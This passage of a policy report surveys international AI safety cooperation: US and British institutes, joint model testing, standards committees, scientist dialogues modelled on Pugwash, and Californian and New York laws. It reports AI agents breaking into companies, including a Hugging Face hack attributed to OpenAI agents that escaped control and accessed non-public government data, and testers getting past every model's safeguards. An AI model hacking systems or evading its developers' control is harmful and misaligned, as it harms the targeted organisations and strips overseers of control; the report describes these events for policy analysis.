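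Companies won concessions on the length of access and on licensing. A draft in May would have allowed up to 90 days of access, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed order also states that nothing in its section on new models authorises compulsory licensing. But the administration has used stronger pressure at least once, when it required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service.

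The order's tests cover only hacking. A model that was poor at cyberattacks but good at helping people make a pathogen would not meet the threshold, so biological and chemical testing still depends on the institute's own agreements with companies. The Congressional Research Service adds that a voluntary scheme has gaps if major developers decline to join, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

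The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the framework for these reviews, but it did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The announcement came weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), but the break-ins can't explain the timing because the June order had already set a 60-day deadline. The framework was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

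Publishing a test of hacking skills could help attackers, but keeping it secret leaves the NSA to set the threshold and judge models against it with no outside check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that independent, federally funded research centres assess the models, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Foreign governments also can't rely on American reviews to protect their own hospitals and banks if they don't know what the reviewers look for.

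### The British institute kept more of its purpose

Rishi Sunak's government set up a £100 million task force on advanced AI and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, Labour's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said its work would not change, but the government narrowed its remit. The institute would leave aside bias and freedom of speech and concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, with a new team on criminal misuse.

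Labour had been in office for seven months by then, and Trump for less than four weeks. The new name fitted the language of both governments, and we can't tell from the dates whether British ministers were thinking mainly of their own priorities or Washington's. Britain announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day.

The evidence that the British institute kept its function is stronger because it publishes more. In December 2025 it reported on two years of tests of more than 30 models. Models completed about half of a set of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. Experts needed ten minutes to find a general way around one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. The testers still defeated the safeguards of every model they examined.

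Britain also kept working on loss of control, which the American mission doesn't mention. In July 2025 the institute started a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI reliable and under human control. Its partners included Canada's safety institute, Amazon and Anthropic, so the fund was a form of international cooperation. The institute's warning about human control, which Andy Burnham read out in November 2026, drew on work that had continued under three prime ministers from two parties.

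Funding partly explains the difference. In 2025 the British institute reported an annual budget of £66 million, roughly eight times what Congress allows the American one. It has used the money to hire many researchers from AI companies and universities, a team that would be hard to rebuild if a government let it go.

Yet the British institute depends heavily on decisions made in other countries. It has no legal power to demand access to a model, and most companies that build the most advanced ones are American. The American block on foreign testers in 2026 interrupted its tests of advanced models despite strong support in London.

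### What the international network tested

Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024, and it first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November, two weeks after Trump's election. Its ten members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, but not China. Haven (2024), in *Navigating Trump's AI Strategy*, doubted that the network would keep American support and advised it to concentrate on catastrophic risks and testing methods, and to avoid setting rules.

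The most demanding joint tests involved only Britain and the United States. In late 2024, their institutes tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. OpenAI's model solved 45% of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, against 35% for the best earlier model in the comparison. It also solved three cryptography problems that none of the other models could. The institutes published these results, which let officials and researchers elsewhere see how fast models were improving at hacking.

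The wider network began with easier subjects. In San Francisco, experts from Britain, Singapore and the United States led a trial on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1. They tested its general knowledge, its performance in several languages and how often it made up facts when summarising a text. They mainly wanted to learn whether institutes that ran the same test would get comparable results.

Singapore and Japan led the second exercise, which members presented in February 2025. Testers gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts concerned privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm. Grades from AI systems sometimes differed from those of human graders, which matters because institutes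 increasingly rely on automatic grading. Few countries have fluent testers in all ten languages, so a single country would have struggled to do this work alone.

A third exercise, in July 2025, focused on AI agents. One group examined fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and another, led by Britain, examined cyberattacks. The participants concentrated on methodological problems and published little about how capable or dangerous particular models were.

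The published participant lists for the second and third joint exercises name nine of the network's ten members, all but the United States. It had not left the network, but it seems to have stopped taking part in the exercises after Trump took office, and the other members continued without it.

In December 2025 the members, who stayed the same, renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator. The network has since published a list of key practices for testing. NIST announced the list on its own site, so the American institute was again promoting the network's work. NIST also lists a joint test by the British and American institutes under their new names, between its assessments of two Chinese models released in June and August 2026. This is the best evidence of recovery so far, and it happened without a change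 of president.

The network still exists, but it only partly serves its purpose, which was to build a shared understanding of severe risks. Most of its published work is about how to test models. Better testing methods are valuable, but a government in Nairobi or Tokyo can't learn from them whether the next model is dangerous. For that, members still depend on what the British and American institutes choose to share.

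### Did the new names protect the work or empty it?

The American renaming may have protected the institute. Officials could have closed it when Trump revoked Biden's order, and the word "safety" made it an easy target. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that, a week before the announcement, Lutnick spoke of giving people a place to ask "Is this a safe model?" and said that the government would not regulate. He apparently wanted the testing but disliked its association with regulation. A statement in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

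The other interpretation is that the government kept the institute but replaced its work. Carvao (2025), a technology policy researcher at Harvard, saw a change of emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". He also found Lutnick's statement somewhat contradictory, because Lutnick promised both to hold AI to national security standards and to free innovators from them. On this view, the government has turned an institute that ranks Chinese models and opposes foreign regulation into a tool of industrial policy.

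The record since June 2025 supports the first interpretation for testing and the second for international cooperation. The institute found flaws in ChatGPT Agent and obtained unreleased models from five companies, which an empty institute would not have done. But those tests mainly served American agencies. The institute's mission no longer includes helping other governments test models, and no treaty or statute requires the sharing it does with Britain.

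The comparison with Britain suggests that the name mattered less than the mission, the budget and the people. Both governments dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, but only the American one gave its institute a mission directed against other countries' rules. Nobody can know whether the American institute would have survived under its old name, but the May 2025 draft, which kept "safety" and the international duties, suggests that at least some officials thought it could.

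Dropping the work on bias and individual rights probably made the institute's remaining work easier to defend. That is a real loss for people who considered those harms part of AI safety, but it may have helped the work on severe risks, because tests for hacking and biological weapons attract support from both American parties. By the same reasoning, a future Democratic administration that restores the old name and the contested subjects could make the institute a target again in 2033.

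### How standards committees work

Technical standards depend less on any one government. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set up a joint committee on AI, known as SC 42, in 2017. It has written standards on AI terminology, risk management and, in ISO/IEC 42001, management systems.

Countries take part through their national standards bodies, and each country has one vote. A government body casts China's vote, but the American vote belongs to the American National Standards Institute, a private nonprofit that takes its positions from a committee of companies, universities and public agencies. A new American president therefore doesn't decide how the United States votes on an AI standard, though federal agencies such as NIST can send experts and argue for a position.

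A standard begins with a proposal. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve it, and several must promise experts to work on it. Those experts write drafts by consensus, which means they try to settle every sustained objection before moving on. National bodies then comment and vote. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members voting approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. If 32 participating countries voted and none abstained, it would take nine negative votes to stop a standard, so neither the United States nor China can block one alone.

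Companies supply many of the experts and pay for their time and travel, and they have several reasons to keep doing so when governments quarrel. A standard that matches a company's existing products saves it money, while one that matches a rival's products costs it money. Customers may ask for proof that a supplier meets a standard. World trade rules also require governments to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so a company that helps write a standard may shape future laws in dozens of countries. By taking part, company engineers also learn what their competitors are planning.

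Even rivals cooperate for these reasons. The American standards body has run SC 42's secretariat from the start. The committee first met in Beijing in April 2018, and its first chair then worked for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker. A year later, American law made it risky for American companies to attend technical meetings with Huawei.

### Huawei and the limits of neutrality

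In May 2019 the Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations to which American companies may not send controlled technology without a licence. The restriction covered information as well as goods, so an American engineer explaining an unpublished design at a meeting attended by Huawei staff could count as an export.

Engineers at standards meetings do this all the time. The Commerce Department issued a temporary licence that allowed work on standards for 5G mobile networks, but removed that permission in August 2019. Published information was exempt, but it was unclear which committees were open enough to qualify. Lawyers for many American companies told engineers to stay away or keep quiet. IEEE, an international engineering association based in New York, barred Huawei's employees from reviewing papers for its journals, then reversed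 the decision within a few days.

Huawei kept attending meetings, so the rule meant to weaken the company gave it more influence over the next generation of standards. In April 2020 six American senators complained that reduced American participation threatened the country's position in 5G. That June, after about thirteen months of disruption, the Commerce Department issued a new rule that let American companies share some technology with Huawei without a licence in order to develop or revise standards, though Huawei stayed on the list.

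This case shows that politics can disrupt work on standards. A single decision in Washington drove participants out of meetings that the US government did not run. But the case also shows why cooperation on standards tends to recover. The senators wanted American companies back in the meetings because a Chinese company was benefiting from their absence, not because they wanted better relations with China. The administration that had caused the problem agreed with them. The institute's current mission includes American "dominance", which gives the United States the same reason to stay involved.

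The recovery also continued after a change of government. In 2022 the Biden administration extended the exception, which had covered only Huawei, to every organisation on the Entity List, including many Chinese companies added since 2020.

The exception covers only less sensitive technology, which leaves an important gap for severe AI risks. Engineers can discuss the format of an incident report or the vocabulary for describing a test, but sharing detailed results on the weapons information a model can provide could still require a licence. Governments are often least willing to let a rival's engineers hear the information that is most useful for preventing a catastrophe.

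### What standards can't do

ISO projects normally take eighteen months to three years, but Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 two months later. A standard that specified tests for GLM-5.2's abilities could be a dozen versions behind when the committee published it. Committees cope by writing standards about processes, which go out of date more slowly than standards about particular abilities.

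To be certified under the ISO/IEC 42001 standard, a company must assign responsibility for AI, assess the risks of its systems, and keep records of what it does about them. An outside auditor checks that these procedures exist and that staff follow them. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. The standard doesn't limit what a model may be able to do or prescribe a test for whether it helps people build weapons, so a company that released a dangerous model could still be certified if it followed every procedure.

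Companies may also ignore the standard unless a customer or a law requires it. The European Union plans to use technical standards to show companies how to comply with its AI Act, which would give some of those standards legal weight. Elsewhere, a company loses little by ignoring the standard, and companies with the weakest safeguards have the least reason to ask for an audit.

Faster or stricter standards would remove only some of these limits. A useful test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons needs questions about how to make them. Committees with members from dozens of countries can't safely circulate such questions or sell them to the public. Standards can define how to run a test, report its results and protect the model during testing, but the dangerous questions have to stay with safety institutes and security agencies, where a minister or president can decide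 who sees the answers.

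## Can contacts between scientists outlast hostile governments?

Contacts between scientists can outlast hostile governments, but they affect policy only when a government is willing to listen. The Pugwash conferences, which brought American and Soviet scientists together to discuss nuclear weapons, began in 1957 and continue today. Leading Chinese and Western AI researchers met again after Trump returned to office in 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report* came out in 2026 without American backing. Governments still decide who gets a visa and what researchers may share.

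### How a scientist channel should work

Diplomats call unofficial talks of this kind "Track II", to distinguish them from official negotiations. In theory they work in four steps:

1. Scientists from rival countries reach a shared understanding of a technical problem, such as whether instruments can detect a secret nuclear test.
2. They meet often enough to believe that colleagues from the other side are arguing in good faith.
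3. They keep a workable proposal ready while their governments are not interested.
4. When a leader wants an agreement, someone with access to that leader puts the proposal forward.

A change of government mainly threatens the last step, in which scientists advise their leaders. A new leader may ignore the scientists who advised the previous one, though those scientists keep what they learned. The earlier steps can continue under a hostile government as long as it lets the scientists meet.

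### Earthquakes and the test ban

Scientists from rival countries do not automatically agree on technical questions. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998), examined official talks in 1958 and 1959 on how to detect underground nuclear tests. In 1958 the experts agreed that a monitoring system was feasible, although they had seismic data from only one underground explosion. New American data then divided them. Each delegation fitted a different formula to the relation between an explosion's size in kilotons, *Y*, and its seismic magnitude, *M*:

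*American: M = 3.65 + log Y*

*Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y*

For a one-kiloton explosion, log *Y* is zero, so the Americans expected a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviets 4.2. The lower the expected magnitude, the more earthquakes a monitoring system has to tell apart from explosions, because weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton test, while the Soviets' final figure was 3,000. The two formulas give the same magnitude at about 45 kilotons, so they differ most on the small tests that a government might hope to hide.

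Barth found that the scientists' readings of the data matched their governments' positions. The Soviet experts argued that a nuclear test ban would be easy to monitor, while the Americans stressed the difficulties. Politics does not explain everything they said. The American physicist Hans Bethe supported a ban, but he also defended a theory that a large underground cavity could muffle an explosion, which would make a ban harder to police. Still, official talks between experts had failed to produce the shared understanding that a channel between scientists needs.

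At Pugwash, scientists were supposed to speak as individuals. At its London conference in September 1962, the British scientists Edward Bullard and William Penney suggested unstaffed automatic seismic stations, which became known as "black boxes". Penney had led the small British delegation at the 1959 talks but had little influence there. Three weeks after the conference, Khrushchev (1962) cited the idea in a letter to President Kennedy. Kennedy replied in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev* that the idea was worth developing intensively, but he wanted more than the two or three stations Khrushchev had in mind. He also insisted on some on-site inspections, because instruments could not always distinguish an earthquake from a bomb.

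The proposal survived the Cuban missile crisis that October. In January 1963 Khrushchev agreed to move two of the proposed stations to suit Kennedy, according to a note published with Kennedy's letter. Officials discussed stations and inspections at ten meetings that month, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. But they could not agree on inspections, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty of that August left out underground tests, which the black boxes were supposed to detect.

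The black boxes, Pugwash's best-documented technical idea, addressed a problem that the treaty avoided. This weakens one of the best-known claims for Pugwash. British Pugwash (2025) presents the black boxes as part of a discussion that influenced the treaty, and Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, notes that people closely involved in the negotiations credited the conferences directly. Pugwash may well have helped to keep the two governments talking.

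### Changing minds about missile defence

The case for Pugwash's influence is stronger on missile defence. In the early 1960s some American scientists concluded that defences against nuclear missiles would make both the United States and the Soviet Union less safe. Each country could respond to the other's defences by building more warheads, which would speed up the arms race. In a crisis, the side that struck first would need to stop only its rival's remaining missiles, so each side would have a reason to attack early.

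In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2022), Rani, a researcher supported by the Forethought Foundation, assesses how far this argument spread. The study draws mainly on work by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who used Soviet archives. Its strongest evidence concerns Mikhail Millionshchikov, the physicist who headed the Soviet delegation. He was deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings with American scientists. Millionshchikov was also one of the chairs of a smaller Soviet-American group that met after the main conferences from 1961 to 1975 (Pugwash, 2025).

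These meetings probably changed Soviet scientists' minds in a way that reading could not have. Before 1957, scientists from the two countries had almost nowhere to discuss nuclear policy with each other. American articles explained why missile defence was bad for the United States, but an American whom a Soviet scientist knew and trusted could explain why it was bad for the Soviet Union. The Americans had developed the argument against missile defence on their own, and Rani finds no evidence that Pugwash produced it.

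The two governments then took eight years to agree. When President Johnson proposed limits in June 1967, the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, still argued for missile defences. By the time the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, Brezhnev had replaced Khrushchev, and Nixon, a Republican, had replaced Johnson, a Democrat. The scientists' shared understanding had survived a change of leader in both countries, which is good evidence that contacts between scientists can keep an idea available for governments to use later.

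It is less clear whether the scientists persuaded their leaders. Soviet participants had personal and professional ties to Brezhnev and other decision-makers, but hardly any record survives of them making the argument directly. Soviet leaders also wanted an arms control success and may have decided that missile defences would not work anyway. Rani thinks it about equally likely that the scientists' argument was crucial and that Soviet leaders would have agreed to limits without it.

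Participants' accounts are more confident. A presentation hosted by ICTP, a physics institute in Italy, lists six agreements that Millionshchikov credited to Pugwash proposals in a 1972 report, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. He had a reason to be generous with credit, because he was trying to justify continued support from the Soviet government (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019, *Article Review Forum No. 852*).

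Access to leaders also differed between countries. Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb* argues that Western scientists had limited political power compared with mass movements. Contacts between scientists may therefore work mainly through the country where scientists have better access to leaders, if the other government is already sympathetic. Some American officials already favoured limits on missile defence, so the main task was to persuade Moscow.

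Scientists may wait decades for a receptive leader. Karnofsky reports that Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, told Pugwash's co-founder Joseph Rotblat that its scientists had been crucial in shaping his views on nuclear weapons. Gorbachev may have been flattering his guest, but one of his advisers, Yevgeny Velikhov, had attended the conferences. But Pugwash is an unusually favourable example. Rani chose it to see how much unofficial talks can achieve at their best, so it is weak evidence of how often they succeed.

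### The AI dialogues

The closest AI equivalent to Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists. IDAIS lists four between 2023 and 2025. At the first, in England in October 2023, the scientists called for global action on AI safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they recommended "red lines" that AI development should not cross, such as systems copying or improving themselves without human approval. In Venice that September, they called AI safety a global public good and urged governments to prepare for emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025, they discussed misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend.

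Building trust requires the same people to keep meeting, and many have returned to the dialogues. According to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, signed the first three statements. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on AI, signed the Beijing and Venice statements, and both men attended the Shanghai meeting. Other participants have included Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

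The Shanghai meeting took place six months after Trump returned to office, so the dialogues have survived one change of US government. That may have been easier because Hinton and Bengio, two of the best-known Western participants, work in Canada, where Washington has less control over them.

The scientists' access to leaders is harder to judge. In June 2024 Xi wrote to Yao to praise his work in education, which suggests that Yao has high standing but not that Xi takes his advice on AI. It is also too early to credit the dialogues with the incident channel between the United States and China, because the break-ins by AI agents in summer 2026 gave both governments their own reason to act. Rubinson (2019) notes in *Pugwash literature review* that the Pugwash conferences are hard to study because they are private. The same is true of the AI dialogues, where privacy helps participants speak freely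 but also makes it hard to tell what they achieve.

The Singapore Consensus is more public. In April 2025 Singapore hosted more than 100 researchers from eleven countries, including the United States and China. They agreed on research priorities in three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) updated the list in July 2026. It includes work on assessing loss of control and on secure ways to test models, and sorts the priorities by policy area, which may help officials find research relevant to a decision.

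The list of research priorities gives scientists a shared agenda, but agreeing on it is easy because it does not commit anyone to fund or carry out the research. The process also depends on the government of Singapore, whose good relations with the United States and China make it a useful host as long as neither pressures it to take sides.

### A safety report without American backing

The governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* to give them a common account of the evidence. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, backed the interim edition published in May 2024, as did the European Union and the UN. The Biden administration also backed the first full edition, which was published in January 2025, nine days after Biden left office.

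The United States did not back the second edition, which Bengio and colleagues published on 3 February 2026. Equitable Futures' newsletter *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that American officials commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. He called the decision "largely symbolic" but said that a wider consensus was better. Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD still nominated members of the edition's advisory panel, and more than 100 experts contributed.

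The report survived mainly because Bengio and colleagues controlled the text, so the United States could withhold its name but could not stop publication. At the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary of each major report line by line. This gives a hostile government more chance to weaken the text, but also makes it harder for governments to disown the findings later. The AI report is more independent, but governments can disown its findings more easily.

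The report also makes no policy recommendations, according to the Australian government's page on Bengio and colleagues. This gives governments less to object to, but a leader who wants to act will need proposals from elsewhere, such as the AI dialogues or safety institutes.

The missing American signature probably matters most in Washington, where an official who wants stricter testing can no longer point out that the administration endorsed the evidence. A British withdrawal would threaten the report itself more, because Britain's science ministry led the project from the start. The project has continued under both Conservative and Labour governments, but no British government has yet wanted to end it. If Britain withdrew, the UN's new scientific panel could take over some of the work.

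### What rivals can safely study together

Even scientists who trust each other may be unable to discuss the most important dangers without helping a rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) considers four risks. Joint work could make AI more powerful everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal sensitive information, or give someone a chance to cause deliberate harm. The paper weighs these risks for four areas of research:

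| Area | More powerful AI everywhere | Help for a rival | Exposure of secrets | Deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about AI systems or computing | Mostly low | Mostly low | Possible, for example about chips or data centres | Hidden flaws could let a country fake compliance |
| Protocols: common procedures and definitions | Low | Low | Low if they avoid security topics | No direct access, but countries may bend rules in their favour |
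| Infrastructure: shared computers and software | Possible, though the added effect may be small | Possible, but easier to detect on shared systems | Depends on what is shared | High without safeguards |
| Evaluations: testing what models can do | Low directly | Higher if testers share ways to bring out a model's full abilities | High for cyberattacks and weapons | Low for shared questions, higher for access to models |

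The paper concludes that verification and protocols are the easiest areas for rivals to cooperate on. Verification often lets the two sides confirm a claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model, without learning anything else. Developers could reduce the risk of hidden flaws by publishing the code and paying outsiders who find problems. Protocols are mostly a record of what both sides already know. A common definition of an AI incident, for example, would help governments compare their records without revealing how their models work.

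Evaluations are harder for rivals to cooperate on because a good test can also show developers how to improve a model. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and some developers then built the instruction into their products. Rivals could more safely test together for false or biased answers than for weapons knowledge, though such answers are less relevant to catastrophic risks.

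These ratings rest on expert judgment rather than measurement. Some of the authors work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety, so they have an interest in finding topics that rivals can discuss. But their reasoning fits the Cold War record. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions. It could share them because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

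The safety institutes' joint testing is therefore a poor model for work between the United States and China. Britain and the United States can test an unreleased model together because they trust each other with the results. Chinese and American scientists could start with verification methods, which any agreement to limit training would need. Like the black boxes, these methods could be ready before either government wanted an agreement.

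### Where governments still decide

Governments can keep scientists apart by refusing them entry. The historian Carola Sachse describes how Cyrus Eaton, the businessman who paid for the first Pugwash conference, said in 1960 that the next conference would be in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. In 2020 Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military, and Biden kept the ban. In 2025 NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, added a second site in Mexico City, partly because some researchers had trouble getting American visas.

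Researchers who can travel may still be unable to share their work. Universities often expect academics to check foreign partners against sanctions lists and check whether export rules cover their subject. These rules can tighten when officials decide a field has become important for security, even if the research has not changed.

Private funding protects a channel from government cuts, but it can fall short or expose the channel to criticism over its donors. Karnofsky reports that the American branch of Pugwash estimated it needed $50,000 for 1963, yet raised only about $21,000 in 1964. Eaton, a sponsor of Pugwash, was friendly with Khrushchev and received a Soviet peace prize, which gave critics a reason to attack the conferences. After Pugwash dropped him as a sponsor, it struggled to replace his money until the Ford Foundation began giving substantial support in 1965.

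American critics called Pugwash a communist front, while Soviet hawks thought it served Western imperialism. Evangelista and colleagues also note that China's government controlled its delegation and that the State Department forbade some American advisers to meet Soviet scientists separately through Pugwash. The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, led to charges against several academics. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a year after his arrest. Such cases can still discourage other researchers from working with Chinese colleagues long after a new government ends the policy.

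American and Chinese scientists continued joint AI research through years of rising tension. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers on AI safety, and it was still ahead in 2022, the last year with complete data. Those years cover most of Trump's first term and the first half of Biden's. However, Americans wrote most of their AI safety papers without a foreign co-author.

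**The US–China science and technology agreement** shows how official cooperation can survive while losing the part that matters for AI. President Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed it in 1979, soon after their countries established diplomatic relations. It provided a framework for government agencies to work together, including on a study of almost 250,000 women in China which showed that folic acid prevents serious birth defects. Presidents from both parties, including Trump in 2018, renewed it, usually for five years at a time.

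The agreement ran into trouble under Biden. In 2023 Republicans in Congress urged him to let it expire, arguing that China could use the research to strengthen its military. Biden extended it twice by six months, in August 2023 and February 2024, while officials negotiated changes. It lapsed in August 2024, and on 13 December the two governments signed a new five-year version, backdated to August.

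The new agreement covers only basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI. It also adds rules on sharing data and protecting researchers. The two governments can therefore still cooperate on subjects such as earthquakes and weather, but the agreement gives no official support to joint research on AI safety. The change happened under one president, so it reflected growing concern about China in both parties more than a change of government.

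The lapse did not stop scientists from working together, because universities and companies do not need the agreement to start a project. Chinese and Western researchers met in Shanghai seven months after the new version excluded AI. But scientists at state institutions may find it easier to get approval and money for work that an official agreement covers. The new version runs until August 2029, about seven months after the next American president takes office, and that administration will have to decide whether to renew it and whether to include AI safety.

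## Can states and provinces keep cooperation going when national governments withdraw?

States and provinces can keep safety rules in force after a national government drops them, but they have rarely kept governments working together on AI. California's AI law restored part of what was lost when Trump revoked Biden's order, and it has survived a year of federal attempts to override such laws. On climate, where states have more experience, California and Quebec have run a joint programme through several changes of government, but the measured effect on emissions has been modest.

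### Why one state's law matters abroad

Several leading AI developers are based in or near San Francisco. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an estimate that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. These companies sell the same models around the world. If California makes one of them publish a safety plan, officials in Ottawa or Seoul can read it the same day. A company that has set up a system to detect and report serious incidents for one regulator can report to a second at little extra cost.

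The same concentration gives California a reason to be lenient, because AI investment has helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed the milder SB 53 a year later (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). California also has little power over developers elsewhere. SB 53 does not exempt foreign companies, but California would struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese developer with no assets in the state.

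### What the state laws require

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as Biden's order. Its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also report regularly to the state on risks from models they use internally, which outsiders would otherwise know little about.

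SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The law sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be and does not require companies to submit models to the government for testing.

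New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, originally provided for penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The state then brought the law closer to California's, cutting the penalties in the process, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes. This gave the two states nearly the same standard, which makes compliance easier for companies that operate in both.

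| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act rules for the most powerful models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Main duties fall on | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The same | Developers above 10²⁵ operations, whatever their revenue |
| Safety plan | Published | Published | Sent to the EU's AI Office under a voluntary code |
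| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Report without undue delay; the code sets 2 to 15 days |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's fines for big companies are much larger than the states'. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million in Europe but only $1 million for a violation in California. The state laws make more information public, though, and foreign regulators can use it.

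Illinois went further than California and New York in 2026 with SB 315, the first American law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). An auditor can check whether a company follows its plan, while those states only require the company to explain how it uses outside assessors.

New York's law requires large developers to pay for the state office that enforces it, which may help the law last because the office depends less on annual budget decisions than the federal institute does. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also lets the office add reporting rules without new legislation. A future governor could still appoint officials who don't want to use these powers.

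### California takes OpenAI to court

The July attack on Hugging Face exposed a weakness in these laws. A loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. Other harm usually counts only if it is catastrophic, although some cases of a model deceiving its developer also count. An AI agent could therefore break into a company and steal data without clearly triggering a reporting requirement.

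California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The suit's two claims rest on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

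The case has already produced information that matters abroad. According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but told investigators of more than 80 (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). California also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026. A state can thus use its courts and subpoenas to uncover facts that other governments need, without an agreement with any of them.

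Canadian provinces can use their courts too. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass shooting at a school, alleging that the company failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The case concerns how a company handles dangerous users rather than loss of control.

### A year of attempts to override state law

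The US Constitution lets Congress override, or preempt, state laws in areas it has power to regulate. Congress has so far declined to do this for AI safety. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reports that a second attempt to attach a ban to unrelated legislation also failed.

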